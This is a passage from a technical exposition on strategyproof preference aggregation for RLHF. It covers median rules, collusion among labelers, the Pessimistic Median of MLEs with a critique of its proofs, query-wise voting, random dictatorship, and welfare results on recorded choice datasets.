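Jia then showed that, for three or more people and any finite number of dimensions, the coordinate-wise median has the lowest worst-case ratio of any strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and uses no randomness. By the rigidity theorem, only rules that pick fixed ranks could have a lower ratio. Flipping an axis turns a rule that picks the second-lowest report into one that picks the second-highest, with the same worst-case ratio. The results of a rule and all its flipped versions are the corners of a box that contains the median. Because total distance is a convex function, it cannot be greater at the median than at the worst corner.

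Treating people differently can help a little in small groups. With four people in three or more dimensions, a rule that counts one fixed person's report twice has a worst-case ratio of 1.41, while the coordinate-wise median has a ratio of at least 1.49. Jia proved that this advantage disappears as the group grows, so no deterministic strategyproof rule guarantees a ratio below 1.55 across all group sizes and dimensions.

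These guarantees apply to people who want an outcome near their ideal point. A labeler with a linear reward who puts a weight of 3 on caution wants as much caution as possible, not a caution level of 3. Suppose three labelers put weights of −1, −1 and 9 on a single feature, and the policy can set it to −1 or 1. The median weight is −1, which has the smallest total distance to the three weights. A policy that follows the sign of the median sets the feature to −1 and gives a total reward of −7, while setting it to 1 would have given 7. A ratio of 1.55 in distance therefore guarantees nothing about social welfare under linear rewards.

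The median still protects against individual lies if the policy can set each feature separately. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a labeler who wants more of a feature reports a positive weight and the median is still negative, no other report from that labeler can make it positive. They base their learning algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on this fact.

### A pact between two labelers

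Taking the median prevents a single labeler from gaining by misreporting, but a group can still gain by misreporting together. In an invented example, three labelers have the weights (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −1) on two features. The policy sets each feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With honest reports, both medians are −1, so the policy is (−1, −1). The first two labelers each get a utility of −2, because the feature each cares about most is set against their preference. If they both report (3, 3) instead, the policy becomes (1, 1) and each gets a utility of 2.

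If both report (1, 1), both medians become 1 and the policy becomes (1, 1). Each gives up a minor preference in exchange for the other's support on a major one, as in the earlier pact over three yes-or-no questions. The table shows everyone's true reward, and what happens if the first labeler breaks the pact and reports honestly.

| | Honest reports: policy (−1, −1) | Pact: policy (1, 1) | First labeler breaks the pact: policy (1, −1) |
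|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler (3, −1) | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second labeler (−1, 3) | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Third labeler (−1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total if the third labeler has (−5, −5) | 6 | −6 | 0 |

Neither partner can gain by lying alone. If the others are honest, the first labeler cannot make the median of the first feature positive, because both other weights on it are negative. The first labeler could make the median of the second feature positive, but that would lower their reward from −2 to −4. The same is true of the second labeler, with the features reversed.

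In the original example, the pact raises total welfare from −2 to 2, the highest total any policy can reach. If the third labeler's weights are (−5, −5) instead, the medians of the honest reports and the two partners' rewards stay the same, but the pact cuts total welfare from 6 to −6, the lowest possible. The median does not depend on how strongly the third labeler objects, so the partners' reports have the same effect whether the pact helps or harms people overall.

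As the last column shows, each labeler still does best by reporting honestly, even when the others keep to the pact. If the first labeler secretly reports honestly while the second keeps to the pact, the first gets 4 instead of 2 and the second drops to −4. The second has the same incentive, and if both break the pact, they are back at −2. The pact is therefore likely to hold only if the partners can check each other's answers or trust each other. A campaign group that fills in its members' comparisons for them would not have this problem.

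The same kind of agreement to misreport works when people care about how far the result is from their ideal. With ideals at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), honest reports give (0, 0). If the first two people both report (1/2, 1/2), the result moves there, which is 0.71 from each of their ideals instead of 1. The earlier theorem of Tang and colleagues also implies that the coordinate-wise median is not group-strategyproof. Tang and colleagues cite a result that the gains from joint lies have no upper limit.

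Tang and colleagues found that any rule that rules out pacts completely (a group-strategyproof rule) and uses no randomness can have a total distance as large as $n-1$ times the minimum, which is 999 times for a thousand people. Lotteries reduce this to about $n/2$ times, at least for rules whose results shift by the same amount as the reports when all the reports shift together. The coordinate-wise median's total distance never exceeds 1.55 times the minimum, so for large groups, full protection against pacts can increase the total distance far more than protection against individual lies does.

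## The Pessimistic Median of MLEs: a median with a margin for error

Median rules usually start from numbers that people report, but labelers in RLHF only pick the better of two outputs. The developer has to estimate each labeler's weights from these choices, and the estimates contain errors. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed the Pessimistic Median of MLEs to keep the median's protection against lying despite these errors. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the weight vector that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable.

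### The algorithm on three labelers

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a weight vector $\hat\theta_i$ to each labeler's comparisons, using nobody else's.
2. Build a confidence set $C_i$ of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Pick one weight vector from every confidence set and take the coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a set of possible medians.
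4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

As a formula, the algorithm chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta_1\in C_1,\dots,\theta_k\in C_k}\big\langle \operatorname{med}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k),\,\phi(\pi)\big\rangle .$$

Pessimistic Social Welfare uses the same formula as the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, but with an average in place of the median. One labeler could steer it by pretending to dislike a feature.

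Each confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate:

$$C_i=\big\{\theta:\ (\theta-\hat\theta_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i\,(\theta-\hat\theta_i)\le f^2\big\},\qquad \Sigma_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_{ij}x_{ij}^{\top}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the difference between the features of the two outputs in labeler $i$'s $j$-th comparison. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions that the comparisons tested more often. Its radius $f$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the margin of error.

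Suppose Ana, Raj and Mei label answers that differ in detail and caution, and the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table gives each weight its own range, extending 0.4 on either side of the estimate.

| | Detail: estimate | Detail: range | Caution: estimate | Caution: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 | −0.9 | −1.3 to −0.5 |
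| Raj | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Mei | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |

The lowest possible median is the median of the three lower ends, and the highest possible median is the median of the three upper ends. On detail, every possible median is positive, so the algorithm sets detail to 1. On caution, the median could have either sign. Setting caution to 1 could result in a loss of up to 0.3, and setting it to −1 could result in a loss of up to 0.5, so the algorithm sets it to 0, which rules out a loss. The resulting policy, (1, 0), has a guaranteed score of at least 0.4. Without a margin for error, the algorithm would have chosen (1, 1), which has a guaranteed score of only 0.1.

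The setting 0 is safe only because a feature at 0 adds nothing to the reward, whatever its weight. If the developer had measured caution from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1, the labelers would have made the same choices, but the safe setting would have been the lowest possible level of caution. So where the evidence is unclear, the system's behaviour depends on where the developer put the zero.

### When the policy can set every feature independently

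The protection against lying requires the lists of average features $\phi(\pi)$ for all possible policies $\pi$ to fill a box. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this a hyperrectangle condition. If each feature runs from −1 to 1, each combination of levels in that range must have a policy that achieves it, including full detail with no caution and full caution with no detail.

Suppose the developer knows everyone's weights exactly, and let $\mu_j$ be the median weight on feature $j$. The policy then maximises $\sum_j \mu_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is the level of feature $j$. In a box, each level can be chosen independently, so the best policy sets $z_j$ to 1 if $\mu_j$ is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, the median is positive exactly when more than half of the weights are positive. The algorithm therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature between "more"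 and "less", regardless of the sizes of the weights.

Without the box, the sizes matter again, and labelers can exploit them. Suppose a short answer has room for detail or caution but not both. Output $a$ has the features (1, 0), output $b$ has (0, 1), and the three labelers have new weights.

| | Weight on detail (reward from $a$) | Weight on caution (reward from $b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
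| Raj | 1 | 4 |
| Mei | 4 | 2.5 |
| Total | 7 | 7.5 |
| Median if all are honest | 2 | 2.5 |
| Median if Ana reports 4 on detail | 4 | 2.5 |

With honest reports, the median weight on caution is larger than the median weight on detail, so the rule picks $b$. If Ana reports a weight of 4 on detail, the rule picks $a$, and Ana's reward rises from 1 to 2 while total welfare falls from 7.5 to 7. Ana could not have changed the majority on either feature, but here the rule compares the two medians, and Ana can move the median on detail.

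The elections behind the $1/k$ bound violate the condition in the same way. Each output has its own feature, so a policy's average features are the probabilities of the outputs. Because these probabilities add up to 1, a policy can raise one feature only by lowering others. The possible policies form a triangle for three outputs and a higher-dimensional version of a triangle for more. The $1/k$ bound does not contradict the guarantee for the median, because they concern different sets of possible policies.

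A theorem by Wojtowicz and colleagues helps to judge how often real systems meet the condition. For a system that chooses between two outputs at a time, they describe the average features it can deliver as

$$\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_z[t_z\,\alpha_z]\;:\;-\tfrac12\le t_z\le\tfrac12\,\big\},$$

where $\alpha_z$ is again the feature difference in query $z$, and $t_z$ expresses how strongly the system favours one of them. Geometers call this shape a zonotope, and its edges run parallel to the feature differences. If some queries offer a choice only about detail and the others only about caution, the shape is a rectangle. If we add queries in which the more detailed answer is also the less cautious one, it becomes a hexagon. The exact condition therefore holds only if the two outputs in every query differ on a single feature. Redefining the features doesn't help in general, since a box with $d$ dimensions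 has only $d$ edge directions, and real queries supply many more.

The condition is no easier to meet for a language model, even though it chooses among many possible answers to a prompt. The average over all prompts can fill a box only if the answers to each prompt fill one too. With ten features that all vary, this requires an answer at each of the 1,024 corners. If the features include detail and brevity, some of these corners are impossible. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy also keeps policies out of the corners. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies to future work. The condition is more plausible for a system with separate switches, such as one for adding references and one for using formal language.

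### What a labeler can gain from the margin for error

Even in a box, the margin for error gives labelers a small reason to exaggerate. For example, the estimates might happen to equal the true weights in the first table. Raj slightly prefers more caution, with a weight of 0.1, but the algorithm cannot tell that the weight is positive. If Raj answers as a person with a weight of 0.6 would, Raj's range becomes 0.2 to 1.0. The possible medians then also run from 0.2 to 1.0, so the algorithm sets caution to 1, and Raj gains 0.1. Total welfare falls from 1.5 to 1.3, because the three weights on caution add up to −0.2.

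If each feature has its own range, the amount a labeler can gain by exaggerating is limited. Suppose a labeler wants more of a feature. If the labeler's range lies wholly above zero, it already counts as a vote for more, and a larger weight does not add a second vote. If the feature is at −1, a majority of the ranges lie wholly below zero, and no single labeler on the other side can change that. So exaggeration helps only if the labeler's own range includes zero and the feature is at 0. The labeler's true weight is then at most twice the margin of error, so moving the feature to 1 gains the labeler at most that much, which was 0.8 for Raj.

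Theorem 4.1 of Kleine Buening and colleagues makes a similar claim about the ellipsoids that the algorithm actually uses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains from any lie at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\sqrt{\phi(\pi)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}\phi(\pi)} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers, $n$ the number of comparisons per labeler, and $c$ a constant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gain is of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$.

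$\kappa_i$ measures coverage, and a high $\kappa_i$ means that the comparisons give little information about the value of some possible policy. Suppose the two answers in every comparison differ by one unit of detail and one unit of caution, and the more detailed answer is also the more cautious one in half of the comparisons. Then $\kappa_i$ is about 1.4. If the answers differ in caution in only one comparison out of a hundred, $\kappa_i$ rises to about 10, and the labeler has to judge about 50 times as many comparisons to get the same bound. Labelers can't affect $\kappa_i$ by lying, because it depends on the comparisons the developer shows them and not on their answers.

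Coverage also becomes harder to achieve as the number of features $d$ grows. If every feature ranges from −1 to 1, $\kappa_i$ is at least $\sqrt d/2$ even with the best possible comparisons. Since the bound on the gain multiplies $\kappa_i$ by another factor of $\sqrt d$, it grows at least in proportion to $d$.

Guarantees for learning from recorded data usually require good coverage of only the best policy. This one requires good coverage of every policy, because honesty has to be optimal whatever the other labelers do, and their answers could steer the system towards any policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues remark that if honesty only has to be optimal when everyone else is honest, it is enough to cover the one policy that the algorithm produces from honest answers.

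### The proof and a gap in it

The proof starts with the case where labelers give the algorithm their exact weights. The algorithm then reduces to a majority vote on each feature, so honesty is exactly optimal for a labeler acting alone, but two labelers can still gain by lying together.

Next, one labeler still reports exact weights, but the developer knows the others' weights only up to their confidence sets. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue feature by feature that reporting these weights honestly remains optimal for this labeler. In the last stage, the developer must estimate this labeler's weights too. Honest answers may now lead to a worse policy for the labeler than the exact weights would, and the proof bounds the difference by the estimation error times $\kappa_i$. Since no lie can beat the exact weights, the labeler cannot gain more than this difference by lying.

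The feature-by-feature argument works if each weight has its own range, as in the first table. But an ellipsoid can be tilted, so that a high weight on one feature is plausible only with a low weight on another. Suppose Mei's comparisons nearly always paired a detailed, cautious answer with a brief, bold one. From her choices, the developer can tell that her two weights add up to about 1 but not how that total is divided between them, and the plausible pairs run from (−1, 2) to (2, −1). The developer knows the other weights almost exactly. Ana's are (0.9, 0.9) and Raj's are (−2, −2).

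On each feature, Raj's weight is the lowest, so the median is the smaller of Ana's and Mei's. If Mei's weights were (−1, 2), the medians would be −1 and 0.9, and setting both features to 1 would give a score of −0.1. Every other setting except 0 on both features could also score below 0, so the algorithm chooses 0 on both. If Ana instead reports (2, 2), the medians equal Mei's weights, which always add up to 1. The algorithm then sets both features to 1, and Ana's reward rises from 0 to 1.8.

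Ana would gain as much after labeling a million comparisons as after a thousand, as long as Mei's data remained this lopsided. But the bound in Theorem 4.1 depends only on Ana's own coverage and shrinks towards zero as she labels more, so the example contradicts the theorem in the first version of the paper, from March 2025. The last stage of the proof also has a gap, because it treats the algorithm's policy as the best one for the labeler's own worst-case reward, but the algorithm chose that policy for the worst-case median.

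A developer can avoid both problems by replacing each ellipsoid with the smallest box around it, which gives every weight its own range again. The limit of twice the margin then applies to each feature. Adding these limits over all features gives a bound that still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and, ignoring constants, is at most $\sqrt d$ times the theorem's bound. The boxes also make the worst case easy to compute from the medians of the lower and upper ends. However, they widen the margin, so the algorithm leaves more features at 0.

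### How much data the welfare guarantee needs

Theorem 4.2 bounds the welfare shortfall when everyone is honest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;c_2\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\sqrt{\phi(\pi^*)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}\phi(\pi^*)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest welfare. The part with $c_1$ allows for the gap between the median weights, which the algorithm uses, and the average weights, which determine welfare. The part with $c_2$ allows for estimation error, and here the comparisons need to cover only $\pi^*$.

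The table leaves out constants and logarithms, sets the coverage factor to 1 and assumes ten features.

| Labelers $k$ | Comparisons per labeler $n$ | Median gap $\sqrt{d/k}$ | Estimation error $k\sqrt{d/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 million | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If features range from −1 to 1 and weight vectors have length at most 1, no policy's average welfare can exceed 3.2, so the bound in the first row is too weak to rule out a policy with zero average welfare. Adding labelers shrinks the median gap but increases the estimation error. With ten times as many labelers, each must judge a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the estimation error the same, and nobody could collect a billion comparisons from one person.

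With one labeler, the theorem matches the usual guarantee for learning from comparisons. With 100 labelers who all have the same weights, the median gap disappears, but the factor $k$ makes the estimation error 100 times that of a single labeler. Fitting one reward model to all their comparisons would instead reduce the error to a tenth of a single labeler's.

This factor seems to come from the proof rather than from the algorithm. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the true weights with other plausible ones, one labeler at a time, and add up the $k$ changes this could cause in the median. But if no labeler's weight on a feature changes by more than some amount, the median changes by no more than that amount, however many labelers there are. If the comparisons cover all features evenly, applying this bound to each feature replaces $k$ with $\sqrt d$, and the estimation error in the first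 row falls from 3.2 to 0.1.

The constants matter too. For the error in each labeler's estimated weights, the proof uses a known bound that includes the factor

$$\frac1\gamma = 2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length of a feature list and $B$ the maximum length of a weight vector. The factor is 5 when $LB=1$ and 150 when $LB=5$. It is this large because decisive choices reveal little about how strong a preference is. With ten features between −1 and 1 and weights of length at most 1, $1/\gamma$ is about 26, and correcting for it takes about 660 times as many comparisons. This is a worst case, and varied comparisons that include close calls would do better.

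The same paper extends both theorems to systems that make several decisions in a row, such as a robot or an assistant that holds a long conversation. Labelers compare whole sequences of behaviour, and the algorithm adds up the features along each sequence. The guarantees have the same form, but the box condition applies to the average features over everything the system does. This condition is harder to satisfy because an early decision affects which situations arise later. The number of steps $H$ also enters the exponent, so $e^{LB}$ becomes $e^{HLB}$. With $LB=1$, going from one step to ten raises the factor from about 5 to about 22,000.

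Kleine Buening and colleagues also apply the welfare bound to labelers who follow a dominant strategy, one that serves them at least as well as any alternative, whatever other labelers do. They show that such a strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, but they do not construct one. They argue that exaggeration cannot lower welfare, since it only helps the algorithm get the sign of the median right. Raj's lie is a counterexample. It lowered welfare even though the algorithm got the sign of the median right, because the average weight on caution had the opposite sign.

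### When the median has the wrong sign

The welfare guarantee depends on a lemma that the coordinate-wise median approaches the average as the number of labelers grows. The lemma assumes that labelers' weights come independently from one distribution in which extreme weights are very rare. The lemma is false as stated because it does not also assume that the distribution's median and mean are equal.

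Suppose 30% of the population has a weight of 1 on some feature and 70% has a weight of −0.1. The average weight is $0.3\times1-0.7\times0.1=0.23$, so the best policy sets the feature to 1. The median weight is −0.1, so the algorithm sets the feature to −1. Average welfare is then −0.23 instead of 0.23. Adding labelers makes this outcome more certain, because the 30% group could by chance be the majority of a small sample but is unlikely to be the majority of a large one.

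The lemma's proof uses the fact that few labelers can have weights far below the average. It then assumes that fewer than half the labelers lie a given distance below the average, however short that distance is. This can be false, because a distribution can satisfy the lemma's assumption and still put most people well to one side of the average. In the example, 70% of the labelers lie 0.33 below it.

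The box condition doesn't prevent this failure, since a single feature that runs from −1 to 1 forms a box. The condition keeps labelers from gaining by lying, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of welfare. The approximation ratio in the example is −1, while the paper concludes that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of labelers grows.

Even if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average, so that the population's mean and median are equal, the median of a sample can be far from the mean. Suppose half the population has a weight of 1.2 and the other half −0.8, which is symmetric around 0.2. In a random sample with an odd number of labelers, either group is equally likely to be in the majority. If 51 of 101 labelers have a weight of −0.8, the weights add up to 19.2, but the median is −0.8 and the algorithm sets the feature to −1. A larger sample does not help, because each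 group is still equally likely to be in the majority. The lemma assumes that many people's weights are close to the average, but in a polarised population few are.

When the developer knows the weights exactly and the policies fill a box, the median gives the best policy if, on every feature, the side with more people also has more total weight. The earlier college-advice chatbot example does not meet this condition, so the median would leave out the grant that a minority badly needs, as pooled fitting did. Averaging the weights would account for that need, but people could then gain by exaggerating.

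Kleine Buening and colleagues published a later version in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract still states that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of labelers and samples increase. The abstract gives coverage as the condition and does not mention symmetric preferences or experiments. The first version contained no experiments and supported the algorithm only with theorems.

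In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues asked which rules for combining people's reported weights are strategyproof. They assume that the developer already has everyone's reports, which removes the estimation error that made the median only approximately strategyproof. They replace the vote on each feature with a vote on each query, so they do not need the policies to fill a box. Under their rules, a majority with weak preferences can still override a minority with strong ones. They prove that drawing one labeler at random, by any fixed lottery, can lose almost all the welfare when a few people care a great deal about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

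## Voting on each query or drawing a labeler at random, tested on recorded choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which labelers vote on queries instead of features. A query here is a request with two possible answers.

### The impact vector

A system's answers depend on its parameters through the logistic curve, so welfare is a complicated function of those parameters. It becomes simple if we first summarise the system by its impact, the average amount by which its answers shift each feature compared with tossing a coin:

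$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

Here $p_z$ is the chance that the system gives the first of the two answers in query $z$, and $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the two answers' features. Labeler $n$'s welfare is $\langle\theta_n,\psi\rangle$, the sum of the impact's entries weighted by that labeler's preferences. It measures how much better off the labeler is than with a coin toss, and is negative if the labeler is worse off.

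Suppose users send three kinds of query equally often. In a detail query, one answer has one more unit of detail than the other. In a caution query, one answer has one more unit of caution. In a trade-off query, one answer has one more unit of detail but one less of caution. The table shows how much each of three labelers gains from getting the answer described instead of the other one.

| Weights (detail, caution) | Detail query: detailed answer | Caution query: cautious answer | Trade-off query: detailed answer |
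|---|---|---|---|
| Leila (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Omar (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Kate (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The totals show that the best system gives the detailed answer to detail queries and the cautious answer to the other two kinds. Its impact is

$$\tfrac13\big[\tfrac12(1,0)+\tfrac12(0,1)-\tfrac12(1,-1)\big]=(0,\tfrac13).$$

It adds as much detail in one kind of query as it gives up in another, and caution rises by a third of a unit per query. Leila and Kate each gain 0.33 and Omar gains 0.67, for a total of 1.33.

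The achievable impacts form the zonotope described earlier, which in this example is a hexagon. It is convex, so mixing two achievable impacts gives another achievable one. The best policy's impact is the point of the hexagon furthest in the direction of the average weights, which is always a corner. A system can get as close to a corner as the developer likes, but reaching it exactly would mean answering without any randomness, which would take infinitely large parameters.

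However, maximising total welfare is not strategyproof. If Leila reports the weights (5, 1), the total for the detailed answer in trade-off queries rises from −1 to 1, and the system switches to that answer. Leila's welfare rises from 0.33 to 1, while the true total falls from 1.33 to 1.

### Rules as menus

A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each labeler their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other labelers' reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues take this result from Barberà and Peleg, who proved it for voting in 1990. Economists call it the taxation principle, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* traces a version for large economies to Hammond.

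To prove this, suppose first that such menus exist. An honest report already gets the labeler the best item on their menu, and a lie can only get them another item from the same menu, so they can't gain by lying. Conversely, suppose the rule is strategyproof. The labeler's menu is then every result they could bring about by changing their report while the others keep theirs, which depends only on the others' reports. If honesty did not get the labeler the best item on this menu, some other report would, and they would gain by lying.

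*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) uses menus to measure how much freedom a rule gives each person. Under a dictatorship, the dictator's menu contains every outcome and everybody else's contains only one. When the developer maximises total welfare, Leila's menu contains every corner of the hexagon, because a large enough report can outweigh the other two reports. But an honest report does not get her the corner she likes best, so the rule fails the test.

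If the developer instead holds a majority vote on each kind of query, Leila can choose between only two outcomes. Omar and Kate agree on caution and trade-off queries, so she cannot change the result there. They disagree on detail queries, so her vote decides between the detailed answer, which gives her a total welfare of 0.33 and is what she gets by reporting honestly, and the brief one, which gives her −0.67.

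### Voting on each query

Theorem 2 of Wojtowicz and colleagues generalises this. Each labeler's weights determine which answer they favour in every query, and a voting rule $f_z$ turns these votes into a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the system always gives the first answer, at −1 it always gives the second, and at 0 it picks either with equal probability. Under the rule, an extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and the system must give any answer that everyone votes for.

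Labeler $n$'s welfare is then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z\,\langle\alpha_z,\theta_n\rangle\big].$$

Given the others' votes, the labeler can choose between at most two values of $f_z$ in each query. Voting for the preferred answer selects the better one and does not affect any other query. An honest report casts the best vote in every query, so it gets the labeler's favourite item from the menu. Larger weights do not help, because they do not change the votes.

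The developer can choose a different voting rule for each query. The rule could be simple majority, or it could give an answer only if two thirds of the labelers want it and otherwise toss a coin or fall back on a default answer. Labelers have no reason to lie under any of these rules.

The argument requires a labeler's welfare to be a sum over separate queries. This doesn't hold for a labeler who mainly wants the system to treat similar cases alike, because they would rather lose two similar queries than win only one. They may do better by voting against their preference on one query to match the result they expect on the other.

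Voting on each query does not stop labelers from making pacts either. In the earlier example, three labelers settled three yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and all three gained by agreeing to vote "yes" on everything.

### Drawing one labeler

Random dictatorship is also a vote on each query. If the lottery draws labeler $n$ with probability $\lambda_n$ and the system answers as that person would, the chance of each answer equals its share of the votes, with labeler $n$'s vote weighted by $\lambda_n$. This share rises with every additional vote and is 100% when everyone agrees, so Theorem 2 applies. Everyone's expected welfare is the same whether the developer draws one person for all queries or a new person for each.

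The developer must fix the probabilities before seeing the reports. In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues also required the developer to announce the probabilities in advance. They dropped this requirement in the later version because honesty is optimal for any fixed probabilities, so labelers don't need to know them.

If each labeler is equally likely to be drawn, Leila and Kate each get a welfare of 0.22 and Omar gets 0.44. The total is 0.89, two thirds of the best possible 1.33. The majority vote on each query happens to give the best total here, and all three labelers would be better off with it. It is also just as strategyproof. But drawing a labeler gives minorities some influence. A group with 20% of the labelers gets its way in at least 20% of cases, while under majority voting it might lose every time.

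Labelers can still gain from a pact when one of them is drawn at random. In the example with three yes-or-no questions, they get an average of 2.33 points each if they answer honestly and 3 each under the pact.

### Replacing the lottery with one set of parameters

Theorem 3 shows that a developer can replace the lottery with a single system, rather than train a separate model for every labeler and pick one at random for each query. Each impact in the interior of the achievable set corresponds to exactly one weight vector, apart from changes that affect no query, so the developer can calculate the lottery's average impact and train a system that has the same impact. Every labeler then gets the same expected welfare as from the lottery, because welfare depends only on the impact. If the lottery's average impact lies on the edge of the set, as it does when all labelers agree on everything,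 a single system can only approach it.

For Leila, Omar and Kate, the lottery's impact is (0, 0.22), and the matching system has weights of about 1.15 on detail and 2.29 on caution. It does not answer every query as the lottery would:

| | Lottery | Single system |
|---|---|---|
| Detail query: chance of the detailed answer | 67% | 76% |
| Caution query: chance of the cautious answer | 100% | 91% |
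| Trade-off query: chance of the detailed answer | 33% | 24% |

All three labelers prefer the cautious answer on caution queries, but the single system gives the other answer 9% of the time. It makes up for this by giving the majority's answer more often on the other two kinds of query. The theorem matches each labeler's average over all queries, so a developer who never wants to override a unanimous vote should also check individual queries. The match also fails if users send a different mix of queries.

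### How much welfare a random draw can lose

Suppose 100 labelers vote on whether medical answers should include a long note on drug interactions. Ten of them take several drugs and give the note a weight of 20. The other 90 slightly prefer shorter answers and give it a weight of −1. Always including the note gives a total welfare of $\tfrac12(200-90)=55$. An equal lottery over labelers includes it 10% of the time and gives −44, which is worse than the 0 from a coin toss. A majority vote never includes it and gives −55.

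The developer could fix this by giving the ten patients more than half of the draws, but would have to know beforehand who they are. Proposition 3 of Wojtowicz and colleagues shows that, whatever the probabilities, there are populations in which the lottery achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare. The proof assumes that the developer cares about more than one person's welfare and must decide on at least two features, but the lottery also fails in the medical example, which has only one.

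In a simple case, two labelers want news summaries to favour opposite parties. Each puts a weight of 1 on their own party, −1 on the other party, and 0.1 on accuracy. The more accurate summary favours one party in half the queries and the other party in the rest. Each labeler always picks the summary that favours their party, so the system gives the more accurate summary half the time, whichever labeler it draws more often. One labeler's gain from the slant is the other's loss, so total welfare depends only on accuracy. The best system would always give the more accurate summary, and drawing a labeler at random achieves none of that possible gain over a coin toss.

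A voting rule with a default would solve this problem. If the system gives the accurate summary unless both labelers reject it, it reaches the best total and remains strategyproof. But the developer has to know in advance that both labelers value accuracy.

How the lottery compares with the best system also depends on the baseline from which welfare is measured. Suppose a summary is worth 1 to a labeler if it favours their party and 0 if it does not, plus 0.1 if it is accurate. The best system then gives the two labelers a total of 1.2 per query, and the lottery gives them 1.1, or 92% of the best. A coin toss also gives 1.1, so the lottery gains nothing over a coin toss. The earlier guarantee that a random draw achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare for $k$ labelers applies to total welfare when no reward is below zero. Proposition 3 concerns only the gain over a coin toss, so the two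 results are consistent.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) obtained a better guarantee by restricting preferences. It assumes that weights and features are nonnegative and that each labeler's weights add up to 1, as do each output's features. The best welfare is then at most about $d^3$ times what random dictatorship achieves, where $d$ is the number of features, however many labelers and outputs there are. In some populations, the best welfare is about $d$ times what random dictatorship achieves. With 15 features, $d^3$ is 3,375, so the guarantee is still weak. The restriction also rules out labelers who want less of a feature, such as the two who disagree about the news.

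Random draws do worse when the system chooses among many answers instead of two. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, studied noisy rankings of $m$ options that are each worth between 0 and 1 to every voter. In the worst case, drawing one voter and taking their top choice achieves only about $1/m$ of the best welfare. For the Borda count, the share is always at least

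$$\frac1\beta\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\beta}}{1+e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the precision of the rankings. The number of options doesn't matter. At a precision of 5 this is about 20%, an improvement on the 16% that Gölz and colleagues had proved. The Borda count makes use of each voter's whole ranking, but this is also what allows voters to bury a rival.

### The tests

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the welfare loss on four sets of choices that people had made in earlier studies:

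- In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The five features include years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Each person made about 400 choices.
- In the food data, 19 people involved with a charity called 412 Food Rescue chose which of two organisations should receive a donation, based on seven features such as poverty and distance. Each made 45 choices.
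- The Moral Machine data come from an online experiment about accidents in which only one of two groups can survive. The features count 20 types of character, such as children, doctors and dogs.
- The Community Alignment data contain choices between chatbot answers.

The last dataset comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) and contains 233,319 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues created it after studying how much preferences differ among 15,000 people in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each. They used a language model to turn the answers into numbers, then reduced the result to 15 features that a person can interpret.

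For each dataset, they fitted a separate weight vector to every person's choices and treated it as that person's true preferences. They assumed the system would face the same queries the people had faced, and computed the impact of each rule exactly. They did not train a chatbot or ask anyone to vote.

The table shows how much of the best total welfare is lost under random dictatorship when everyone is equally likely to be drawn. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people who favour each answer, so a margin of 0.60 means an average split of 80% to 20%.

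| Dataset | Welfare loss | Share of the best welfare achieved | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 84.3% | 0.66 |
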